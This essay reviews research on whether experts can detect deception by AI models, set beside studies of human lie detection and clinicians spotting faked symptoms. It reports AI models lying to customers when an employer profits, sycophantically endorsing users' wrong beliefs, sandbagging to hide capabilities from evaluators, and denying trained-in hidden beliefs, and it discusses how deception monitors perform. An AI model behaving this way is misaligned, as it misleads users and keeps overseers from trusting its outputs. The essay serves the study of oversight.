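# How reliably domain experts can tell when an AI system is deceiving them

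## What an expert is asked to judge, and how reliability is measured

AI systems now draft medical advice, legal memos and software, and the organisations that use them often ask a domain expert, someone with long training and practice in a field such as medicine or programming, to check the result. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. They make mistakes, and researchers have also recorded them misleading people about things they answered correctly when asked neutrally. The evidence on whether knowledge of a field helps people notice when a model is misleading them comes from research on lie detection, clinical judgment and expert review of AI output.

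Suppose a physician tells a model about an anxious patient who has read about a supplement and is enthusiastic about it. The model replies, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety" (an example sentence from *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The physician could be asked to judge whether the advice is wrong, whether it is misleading, and whether the model has information that contradicts its answer.

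The physician can use medical knowledge to judge whether the advice is wrong by checking the claim against the trials and the guidelines. If the trials are small or negative, the claim fails.

It helps less with misleading advice, because advice can mislead without containing one false sentence. Besides plain fabrication, Shi and colleagues describe omission, where the answer leaves out a fact the reader needed, and pragmatic distortion, where true statements lead the reader to a false conclusion through framing or emphasis. A physician who knows the literature may spot a missing trial. A slanted emphasis is harder to spot. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, give the example of a treatment summary that presents the same data either as "70% of patients improve" or as "30% of patients experience adverse effects".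 (The two figures are not strict complements, but the point about framing survives.)

They also ran an experiment in which 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read a model's analysis, and could then revise their answers. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong, and 5.6% of the time when it was right. Some of them explained that a phrase in the analysis had caught their attention, or that it had made a risk seem more important. The participants were recruited online, and nobody verified their training. Because no group read the same facts in a different wording, the experiment can't show that wording alone caused these reversals.

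Medical knowledge gives a physician little insight into why a model made a false claim. Shi and colleagues list three ways in which the same sentence about the supplement could arise. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible completion. It may have the unfavourable evidence but agree with the user anyway because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that would be served by the user holding a favourable belief about the supplement. A physician who knows that the supplement does not work can tell that the sentence is false, but not which of these produced it. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes the same point about politicians, who may sincerely believe a claim that a fact-checker can show to be false.

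A model that gives correct advice may still be dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy, which is whether a model's belief matches the facts, from honesty, which is whether its statement matches its belief. A model that holds a mistaken belief and asserts the opposite would be lying, even though its statement happens to be true.

### Deception, error, sycophancy and sandbagging

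Deception by an AI system is output that systematically misleads people in the service of some goal other than informing them. This definition comes from *AI Deception* (2023) by Peter Park and colleagues, who chose the word "systematically" to exclude false beliefs that a system causes by coincidence. They did not require that the system aim to create a false belief, since it is controversial whether today's systems have goals or beliefs at all. An error is false or misleading output that serves no such goal and occurs because the model lacked the fact or garbled it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, also titled *AI Deception*, draws the same distinction.

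Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear or already believe, even when it is wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, reviews evidence that general-purpose models repeat their users' stated views, agree with statements they can identify as false, and endorse wrong beliefs more often after training that makes them warmer. If a physician mentions a hunch in a question, the model may therefore present it as a finding.

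Researchers disagree on whether sycophancy is deception. The UN board counts flattering users whom the system knows to be wrong as a form of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, exclude sycophancy from the kind of deception they want to detect, on the practical ground that developers can measure it from behaviour and train against it, whereas a strategically deceptive model might try to defeat such tests. Under Park's definition, a sycophantic answer is deceptive if it misleads systematically and serves to please the user. Sycophancy is most clearly deceptive when the model demonstrably had the right answer.

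Sandbagging is when a model hides its capabilities during testing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that a developer may then release the model with too few safeguards because the tests made it look harmless. Sandbagging misleads evaluators, and a physician would rarely encounter it in a consultation.

The people who try to detect deception also differ in what they know and what they can see. Professional lie catchers, such as police officers and polygraph examiners, specialise in judging whether a human speaker is concealing something. They look partly for signs of strain. Smith and colleagues note that interrogation works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be more stressed when they lie. There is little reason to expect similar signs in generated text. AI auditors test models for a living and can see more than the text. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits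 Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe levels of access ranging from a model's replies, to the probabilities it assigns to words, to its internal layers of computation. In their lie-detection test, access to a single internal layer was crucial, while more queries and more computing power helped modestly. The physician sees only the model's replies and can ask follow-up questions.

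### How anyone knows that a model deceived

To measure how well a judge detects deception, researchers need answers that they can confidently label deceptive or honest. With human speakers, an experimenter can ask half the participants to lie about something they have just done. Smith and colleagues argue that good examples are largely missing for models, because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. To find out, one would have to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice raises the same doubt, because it is probably executing a learned response without aiming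 to make Alice believe anything in particular.

So researchers use substitutes. The easiest is to instruct a model to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under prompts that pushed it to lie. One problem with this method is that the model may only be role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which it played a secret service agent whom the President asked about a security breach. It denied the breach but also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, which looks more like writing fiction than trying to fool anyone.

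Lying under instruction is also weak evidence that a model would lie without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents whose employer would profit from denying customers what they were owed. On average, the models lied in about 24 to 25% of the scored conversations with the incentive alone, and in about 69% when explicitly instructed to deny the claim. With the most suspicious customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 9% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed at or near zero in both conditions.

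Another substitute is to train a model to deceive. Cooney and colleagues object that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it may have come to believe the claim or may merely be reciting it. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They then built thirteen new ones whose hidden beliefs show up in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. One of these models "believes" that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. This is about as convincing as the evidence gets, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is circular, because proving a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.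 The test set can therefore contain only lies that somebody has already found a way to detect.

The third common method compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers under neutral conditions. In MASK, Ren and colleagues asked each model about the same fact three times without pressure, discarded cases with inconsistent replies, and counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted the neutral one. The customer-service study likewise scored a conversation only if the model had first identified, with no customer present, what the customer was owed. These checks rule out most cases in which the model didn't know the answer. But they assume that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes, and Smith and colleagues found that it may not. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the idea.

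The labels are also noisy. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand, the hand labels agreed with their automated labels 86.4% of the time. If the hand labels are right, a flawless judge would score only about 86% against the automated ones. A study that shows physicians planted false answers avoids these problems, but it measures whether they catch falsehoods, not whether they would recognise deception.

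### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

If the labels are sound, two numbers describe how well a judge performs. The hit rate is the share of deceptive answers that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest answers that the judge flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that watch models for misbehaviour, reports the miss rate (one minus the hit rate). A good judge needs both a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

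People who judge other people tend to err the opposite way. This tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants is called truth bias, and it makes people more accurate on truths than on lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis in which untrained people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. When lies and truths are equally common, the bias changes which mistakes people make but has little effect on how many they make.

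How likely a flagged answer is to be deceptive depends not only on the judge's skill but also on the base rate, meaning how common deception is among everything the judge examines. If a reviewer reads 10,000 answers and flags 70% of the deceptive ones and 20% of the honest ones, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the 10,000 are deceptive.

| | 1 answer in 100 is deceptive | 30 answers in 100 are deceptive |
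|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 100 | 3,000 |
| Deceptive answers flagged | 70 | 2,100 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1,980 | 1,400 |
| Share of flagged answers that are deceptive | 3.4% | 60% |
| Reviewer's overall accuracy | 79.9% | 77% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 99% | 70% |

At the low base rate, the reviewer is right about 80% of the time, while a colleague who passed every answer would be right 99% of the time but catch no deception. At the high base rate, the reviewer's accuracy is slightly lower, but the flags are far more useful because each is now more likely to be right than wrong. Overall accuracy is therefore an inadequate measure on its own. Many researchers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of honest answers that the judge correctly passes. For this reviewer it is 75% at any base rate. This makes it useful for comparing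 judges across studies, but a hospital can't use it alone to decide how to respond to a flag.

The table is calculated from the base rate *b*, the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*. The share of flags that are right is *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*). Equivalently, a flag multiplies the prior odds of deception by *H*/*F*, here 3.5. At a 1% base rate, odds of 1 to 99 become 3.5 to 99, and at a 30% base rate, odds of 3 to 7 become 3 to 2. For half of the flags to be right at the 1% base rate, a reviewer with the same 70% hit rate would have to cut false alarms from 20% to about 0.7%. Even without that improvement, the flags have some use as a filter at this base rate if a second check takes little effort, because they pick out about a fifth of the answers, including 70% of the deceptive ones.

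In real screening, too, the number of mistakes of each kind depends on the base rate, the accuracy of the test and the threshold for calling a result positive, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The National Academies calculated in an appendix that if at most one employee in 1,000 is a spy, hundreds of honest employees would fail the polygraph for each spy it catches, even on optimistic assumptions. *HALLMARK* (2026) found something similar for AI tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fabrications but raised far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well models foresee unethical actions that an AI system has not yet taken, and assumes a base rate of 8%.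 It treats a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the cases and at least 70% of its flags are right, a standard that none of the models met. To meet it, a monitor that misses exactly a quarter of the cases would need a false alarm rate below about 2.8%.

Nobody knows the base rate of deception in the answers that physicians or programmers read, and it probably varies widely between models and settings. In the customer-service tests, under incentive alone, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to more than half for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A reviewer equally skilled at judging both models would therefore be wrong every time they flagged GPT-5.5 for deception, but usually right when they flagged DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

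Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated physician gives verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. Calibration helps colleagues decide which warnings to act on, but only if the judge also has some ability to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. If 1% of answers are deceptive, a reviewer who puts the chance of deception at 1% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone identify the deceptive answers.

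The model's confidence is a separate measure, and a poor guide to whether its answer is true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate both how likely an answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. For deceptive answers, the models often rated their ability to defend the answer well above its likelihood of being true. Human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated as easier to defend.

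## How well professionals detect lies told by people

Most of what researchers know about detecting lies comes from experiments in which some participants lie and others tell the truth, usually on camera, and a second group judges who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, a difference caused by truth bias, the tendency to believe what people say.

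These judges correctly labeled 47% of lies as lies, but also mislabeled 39% of truthful statements as lies. When one of them calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is one therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

In the typical study, each judge saw 16 strangers speak for a little under a minute each and had to decide immediately whether each was lying. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had training, knew the speaker, or could use an aid such as a polygraph chart, a scoring system for statements or repeated viewings of the tape. The 54% success rate therefore applies to unaided first impressions of strangers, not to the judgments of a detective with a case file and two weeks to work on it.

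Results on the narrower task vary little. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across 292 groups of judges, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%, and the extreme results came mostly from small studies. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated the standard deviation between studies at 4.5 percentage points. Much of the variation is in how suspicious the judges were. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53).

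Bond and DePaulo note that truths seem more honest to judges than lies do, by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. But they also conclude that decades of attempts to raise accuracy have never made it high enough to be of much practical use.

### Police officers, judges and psychiatrists

Of the people who judged statements in the meta-analysis, 2,842 had jobs that might have taught them to spot lies. They included police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. The best comparison comes from 19 studies that showed the same statements to professionals and to other people. The professionals did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.055. Even the top of that interval would be a negligible advantage for the professionals.

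Across all the studies, professionals were slightly more accurate than nonprofessionals, at 54.5% compared with 53.3%. The difference shrinks to half a percentage point after adjusting for differences between the studies, such as whether the judges could hear the speaker.

*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) also found, across 108 studies with 16,537 participants, that professional lie catchers were no more accurate than students and other citizens. Accuracy had no significant relation to experience, education, age or confidence. The result on experience suggests that the work itself doesn't teach people to detect lies.

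Aamodt and Custer thought this could mean that nobody is good at detecting lies, or that the experiments took away what a good lie catcher needs. They argue that detection works best when the judge has seen how the speaker normally behaves, the answers are spontaneous and the speaker has something to lose. Few if any of the studies met those conditions. Bond and DePaulo could test the first condition. Judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who hadn't. That is an improvement, but these judges were still wrong almost half the time.

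Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis, in 2008, examined whether the average conceals a few excellent judges among many poor ones. It found that individuals hardly differ in their ability to detect deceit, according to *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). Their scores on any one test vary a good deal because of luck. Someone whose true accuracy is 54% has about a 7% chance of judging at least 12 of 16 statements correctly, so in a study with 41 such judges, about three would score 75% or better without any special ability.

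### Wrong cues or weak cues

Hartwig and Bond asked why accuracy is so low. Judges may be looking at the wrong things, or liars may behave so much like honest people that there is little to see.

To separate the two, they used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952. It assumes that a judge can't directly observe the thing being judged, such as a lie or a tumour, and has to infer it from cues. A cue's correlation with the truth is called its validity, and its correlation with the judge's verdict is called its utilisation. The model is named after a lens because the cues stand between the judge and the truth, as a lens stands between an eye and an object.

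Hartwig and Bond collected correlations between 66 cues and people's judgments of whether someone was lying. For the link between cues and actual lying, they drew on an earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 120 studies. A positive correlation means that people who show more of a cue are more likely to be judged liars, or to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
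|---|---|---|
| Account seems ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Account is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Voice sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Account has many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Speaker averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Speaker makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The judges rely on each of these cues more than its validity justifies, but they generally interpret them in the right direction. Across the 57 cues with enough data, the cues' correlations with judgments of deception correlated at 0.59 with their correlations with actual deception. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both relationships on the same speakers, the figure was 0.72. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably interpreted in the wrong direction.

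People seem to detect lies somewhat better than their stated beliefs about lying would suggest. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze aversion was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51, though it has almost no connection with lying. But when people judge an actual speaker, gaze aversion affects their verdicts less than 30 other cues do.

The lens model also gives an equation for how accurate a judge can be:

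*r*<sub>acc</sub> = *R*<sub>Dec</sub> × *R*<sub>Per</sub> × *G*

Here *r*<sub>acc</sub> is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. *R*<sub>Dec</sub> measures how well the best-fitting formula can predict lying from the cues, and *R*<sub>Per</sub> how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts from the same cues, which is roughly a measure of how consistently they use them. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judges give the cues about the right relative weights. With Hartwig and Bond's estimates, the equation reads

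0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The main problem is weak cues: the predictability of lying itself is the smallest number on the right. If the judges weighted the cues perfectly (*G* = 1) but remained as inconsistent as before, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach 0.36. A review of 249 studies of human judgment in other fields found an average predictability of 0.80. If lying were that predictable, the same judges would reach about 0.47 without any improvement in their own judgment.

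I would put less trust in the 0.93 than in that conclusion. Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure *G* directly, so they obtained it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers. This assumes that whatever the formulas miss about lying has nothing to do with whatever they miss about the verdicts. The full equation has a second term for that overlap:

*C* × √(1 − *R*<sub>Dec</sub>²) × √(1 − *R*<sub>Per</sub>²)

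where *C* is the correlation between the two sets of errors. Nobody had reported *C* for lie detection. With values typical of other fields, 0.02 to 0.06, *G* falls to somewhere between 0.73 and 0.86. But even at the bottom of that range, perfect weighting would lift accuracy only to about 0.27.

A more basic limit is that *R*<sub>Dec</sub> covers only the cues that researchers thought to record. Nearly all of these are features of the speaker's behaviour and words, and they don't include, for example, a bank statement that contradicts the speaker's story.

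### Belief by default and trained suspicion

The lens model explains why judges can hardly separate lies from truths, but not why they call most statements true. The most influential explanation for that tendency is the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. According to the theory, people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. Levine considers this sensible because most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

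People stop assuming that others are honest when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine (2026) writes in *Automated Trust* that without such a cue, people do not consider at all whether they are being told the truth.

Truth bias also ties accuracy to the base rate, which Levine and Hee Sun Park expressed as a simple weighted average. With Bond and DePaulo's figures it becomes

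accuracy = 61% × share of honest statements + 47% × share of lies

People should be right about 60% of the time when nine statements in ten are honest, and about 48% of the time when nine in ten are lies. Nearly all the experiments use an even split of truths and lies, which is far from everyday life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory and discusses the implications of that split.

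The experiments also differ from everyday life in that judges must give a verdict on every statement, so they have to consider lying even when nothing prompts them to. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that their figure for truth bias (people judged about 56% of statements true) may therefore understate how readily people believe each other outside the laboratory.

Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin argued in 2002, in a paper titled "He's Guilty!", that professionals who question suspects have shifted somewhat from the usual default of believing people toward suspecting them of lying. They found that training and experience made people more likely to call a statement a lie, but no better at telling lies from truths. They called this investigator bias.

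Across all the studies in the larger meta-analysis, professionals were slightly more suspicious than other people, judging 52% of statements true compared with 56%. But when both groups judged the same statements, the figures were 54% and 56%, a gap that chance could explain. Bond and DePaulo also point out that students in these experiments usually judge other students, whereas professionals rarely judge their peers. People may be less willing to suspect someone who resembles them.

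It is easier to change how suspicious a judge is than how well the judge tells lies from truth. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models 700 written statements by people, half of them lies or close to it, and instructed the models to apply one of seven theories of deception. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human figure. Accuracy varied only from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements that the models judged true varied from 32%, under a theory that focuses on checkable details, to 88%, under truth-default theory. Letting the models consult passages from the theory's main publications, as they could in half of the runs, made no detectable difference to accuracy. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had little evidence, but did not give them better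 evidence.

### Gifted lie catchers and high stakes

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan dispute the idea that everyone is about equally bad at detecting lies. Ekman argues that when the stakes are high, liars feel strong emotions such as fear or guilt, which show in brief facial expressions and other behaviour that they can't fully control. A skilled observer could learn to see these signs. In most experiments, though, little happens to liars who are caught, so they may not feel the emotions that produce them.

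He and O'Sullivan also found groups that scored well, including Secret Service agents and groups with a particular interest in deception (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019, *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*). O'Sullivan then looked for outstanding individuals. She showed lawyers, police officers and therapists up to three sets of videos, in one of which people said whether they had stolen $50. Of more than 13,000 people, 31 did well enough for her to call them "wizards", according to Payne's *Washington Post* article, *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*.

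Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, replied that chance would produce such scores. As a simplified example, if 13,000 people with no special gift each judge 30 videos, with a 54% chance of being right about each, about 38 of them will get at least 24 right (80%). O'Sullivan's screening had several stages and not everyone saw every set, so this calculation doesn't reproduce her study. But it shows that 31 high scorers out of 13,000 are no evidence of a gift until they repeat the performance on new material.

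In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (not the Charles Bond of the meta-analyses) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He assessed promising judges twice, with four tests, and identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment. Two assessments are better evidence than a single high score. If the result holds up, a few people may be able to detect lies this accurately, at least with the kinds of speakers they deal with at work. But an organisation would have to test a great many employees to find one, and job titles wouldn't help much with the search.

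In twenty studies that varied how much speakers had at stake in being believed, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers were more motivated, by 0.17 standard deviations. Comparisons across studies showed no such advantage, but they did show that motivated speakers look more dishonest whether or not they are lying. On silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. An innocent suspect may therefore look guilty just from fear of not being believed.

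Bond and DePaulo add that researchers have studied murderers' lies and lies in criminal interrogations, and that accuracy on high-stakes lies is still within a few points of 50%. Ekman's supporters can reply, perhaps rightly, that few of these studies reproduce a real interrogation, but it is harder to establish who was lying in cases further from the laboratory. The theory has also lost ground among deception researchers. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 survey in which these researchers held leakage in low regard as a way of detecting lies and considered the amount of detail in a statement the best-supported cue.

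### Questions, evidence and training

Merely talking to a speaker doesn't help a judge detect lies, though asking questions might, given how little behaviour reveals. In direct comparisons, people who interacted with the speaker did not detect lies significantly better than people who watched. They were also more inclined to believe the speaker. Across all the studies, judges believed 65% of statements when the speaker was talking to them and 56% when the speaker was talking to a third person.

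What the questioner asks and already knows seems to matter much more. Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), a summary of Levine's work, reports that expert questioning can bring accuracy to as much as 77%, and that withholding evidence brought it to 85%. Suppose an investigator has a receipt showing that an employee was in a shop on Tuesday. If the investigator produces it at once, a guilty employee can make up an innocent reason for the visit. If the investigator first asks what the employee did on Tuesday, an innocent employee will probably mention the shop, but a guilty one may leave it out or deny having been there. The investigator can then use the receipt to expose the lie, with little need to judge the employee's manner.

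Unexpected questions can also help. Cash and colleagues describe a study that asked liars and truth tellers for things they were unlikely to have prepared, such as a drawing of the layout of a room, and could then classify 80% of both groups correctly. (Structured interviews build on the same idea.)

These are the best results of particular methods, so Bond and DePaulo's warning about exceptional scores applies to them too. But they deserve to be taken more seriously than the high scores of wizards, because the methods change the evidence available to the judge. In the lens model, they raise *R*<sub>Dec</sub>, which limits how accurate any judge can be. They also resemble how people discover lies in ordinary life. People whom researchers asked how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. The discovery usually took days, weeks or months and involved physical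 evidence or other people.

Training people in which cues to watch for does not change *R*<sub>Dec</sub>, so the lens model predicts small gains, and studies of training have broadly found this. Levine (2018) observes that courses on body language are nevertheless easy to sell, because people everywhere already believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, and the courses reinforce that belief.

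Courses on verbal cues have a better foundation, since details and consistency have at least some validity. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) found that people's beliefs about verbal cues were associated with how well they recognised truths but not with how well they recognised lies. This association can't show what a course would achieve, but it suggests that someone who knows honest accounts are rich in detail may become better at believing honest people while missing as many liars as before.

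### What carries over to text from a model

Seeing and hearing people adds little to a judge's ability to detect their lies beyond what a transcript provides. Judges who saw only silent video scored 50.5%, barely better than guessing. They did better with a written transcript, and about as well with a transcript as with full sound and picture. An expert used to judging people in person therefore loses little useful information when reading a language model's output, which comes without a face, voice or gestures.

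The verbal cues are a greater concern. Human liars tend to give fewer details, presumably because they have to invent them and keep them consistent, and because details can be checked. A language model can produce a dose, a date and a journal title as easily for a false claim as for a true one, so there is no obvious reason why its deceptive answers should contain less detail. The same goes for hesitation and clumsy phrasing. Cash and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe rehearsed statements, whether true or false, and most of what a model writes reads as if rehearsed.

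We also can't assume that the 54% figure applies to a physician who reads a model's advice. The judges in these experiments had to decide whether a stranger had really liked a friend or stolen some money. They had no independent knowledge of the matter and couldn't look anything up. Markowitz and Levine note that their AI judges also lacked evidence and confessions, the two best ways to detect deception. A physician often knows the subject better than the experimenters' judges could have known theirs and can consult the trials, so the physician's position is closer to that of the investigator with the receipt.

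The investigator, however, already suspected something. Levine's *Automated Trust* calls fact-checking the gold standard for establishing whether information is accurate, and it begins with students who used references that an AI system had made up. The students could have discovered this in a few minutes by searching a library catalogue, but students who have no reason to doubt a reference don't check it. An expert who reads mostly accurate answers may likewise have no reason to check them until one contradicts something they already know.

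## Whether clinicians notice faked symptoms

A patient who fakes an illness misleads a clinician about the clinician's own subject, whereas the speakers in most lie-detection experiments talk about things their judges know nothing about. Faked symptoms are therefore the closest human parallel to a model that misleads a physician about medicine. Clinicians call it malingering when someone deliberately invents or grossly exaggerates symptoms for an outside reward, such as compensation or avoiding prosecution.

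Much of the research concerns neuropsychologists, who use tests of memory, attention and reasoning to find out how an injury or illness has affected someone's brain. They normally assume the person taking the tests is trying. But anyone can do badly on purpose, so to catch fakers they have to know how a faked bad result differs from a real one.

### Test results from children told to fake

In 1988 David Faust, Kathleen Hart and Thomas Guilmette asked children to fake impairment on neuropsychological tests and had practising neuropsychologists interpret the results. In a companion study with Hal Arkes, they did the same with adolescents. Most of the neuropsychologists attributed the results to brain dysfunction, and they were generally confident. Without a warning that some results might be faked, none of them raised faking as a possible explanation.

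A low expected base rate can explain why nobody thought of faking. A request to interpret a child's test results doesn't suggest that the child is pretending, and a clinician who thinks that children rarely fake will usually be right to look for an illness instead. But it can't explain why clinicians did so poorly once they were looking for faking. Faust and colleagues also told clinicians that half of the results came from fakers, and detection still fell well below chance, according to Isler's (1997) dissertation reviewing this research, *Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices*. In a 1978 study by Heaton and colleagues, ten experienced neuropsychologists received the same warning about adults, and their accuracy ranged from chance to 20% above it.

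Critics such as Erin Bigler objected that neuropsychologists don't work only from a folder of scores. They also choose the tests, take a history, interview the patient and observe their behavior. McCaffrey and Lynch wrote in 1992 that sweeping conclusions from such studies "unjustly malign the field".

In later research, psychologists judging from test scores alone did much better. Trueblood and Binder (1997), in *Psychologists' accuracy in identifying neuropsychological test protocols of clinical malingerers*, showed psychologists test results from four real malingerers and two people with severe head injuries. Between 0 and 25% of the psychologists missed the faking, depending on the case, and 3 of the 26 who saw a genuine patient's results wrongly called them faked. By then psychologists knew more about malingering. The faking was also unusually blatant, since all four malingerers had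 scored below chance on a memory test.

Neuropsychologists at five Dutch hospitals provided a better test of Bigler's objection in 2012 and 2013. After reading the files of their own outpatients and interviewing them, 31 clinicians predicted who would fail two tests designed to catch exaggeration and poor effort. Of the 30 patients who failed both, the clinicians had expected problems with 16, a hit rate of 53%. They had also expected problems with 35 of the 173 who passed both, a false alarm rate of 20%.

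A suspicion from one of these clinicians therefore raised the odds of a problem by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.2 when people judge whether strangers are lying. The file and the interview helped somewhat, but the clinicians were right about only 76% of the patients, and they would have been right about 85% if they had suspected nobody. The study is limited because it assumes the two tests were correct and leaves out 68 patients who passed one and failed the other. The clinicians also said that taking part had made them more alert to exaggeration, which may be why they suspected more patients than failed the tests.

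### Actors in the consulting room

To measure the quality of care, health researchers often send doctors unannounced standardized patients, who are trained to present the same scripted illness at every visit. The researchers also record how often a doctor realises that the patient isn't real. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review from 2009, found three reports of this detection rate, which was about 3%. In a study of online consultations in China, *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten people recruited from a college (none of them medical students) trained for a week and then described either hives or a child's diarrhoea. No doctor voiced suspicion.

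People who fake symptoms for these studies don't need to be professional actors. For *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, researchers deliberately chose ordinary people over trained performers and prepared them over two months. Doctors also sometimes know that a visit may come. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), a study of primary care practices in New Jersey, 59 of the 64 providers had volunteered.

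These detection rates show that doctors rarely notice a well-prepared fake in the ordinary course of work, but not that they are unable to. Almost every patient a doctor sees is real, and experts write the scripts so that the symptoms fit together. Doctors may also have doubts that they don't mention. Because the studies don't count how often doctors suspect real patients, the false alarm rate is unknown.

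In 2002, Hickling and colleagues sent six actors to a treatment centre to simulate post-traumatic stress disorder. The clinicians at first detected none of them. After learning that some of their patients were faking, they identified half of the actors but also misclassified 57% of the genuine patients. Six actors are too few for a precise estimate, but the warning seems to have made the clinicians more suspicious without making them better at distinguishing actors from genuine patients. Police officers show the same pattern after training in lie detection.

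In 1973 the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan published the most famous and least trustworthy study of this kind in *Science*. He reported that eight volunteers had gone to psychiatric hospitals under false names and complained of hearing voices, as the psychiatrist Kaplan (2020) recounts in a review of Susannah Cahalan's book *The Great Pretender*. The twelve hospitals involved admitted all of them, and all but one received a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They stayed for 19 days on average. Rosenhan argued that once the hospitals had labelled the volunteers schizophrenic, nothing the volunteers did could remove the label. Generations of students learned the chart note "Patient exhibits writing behavior," according to MDedge.

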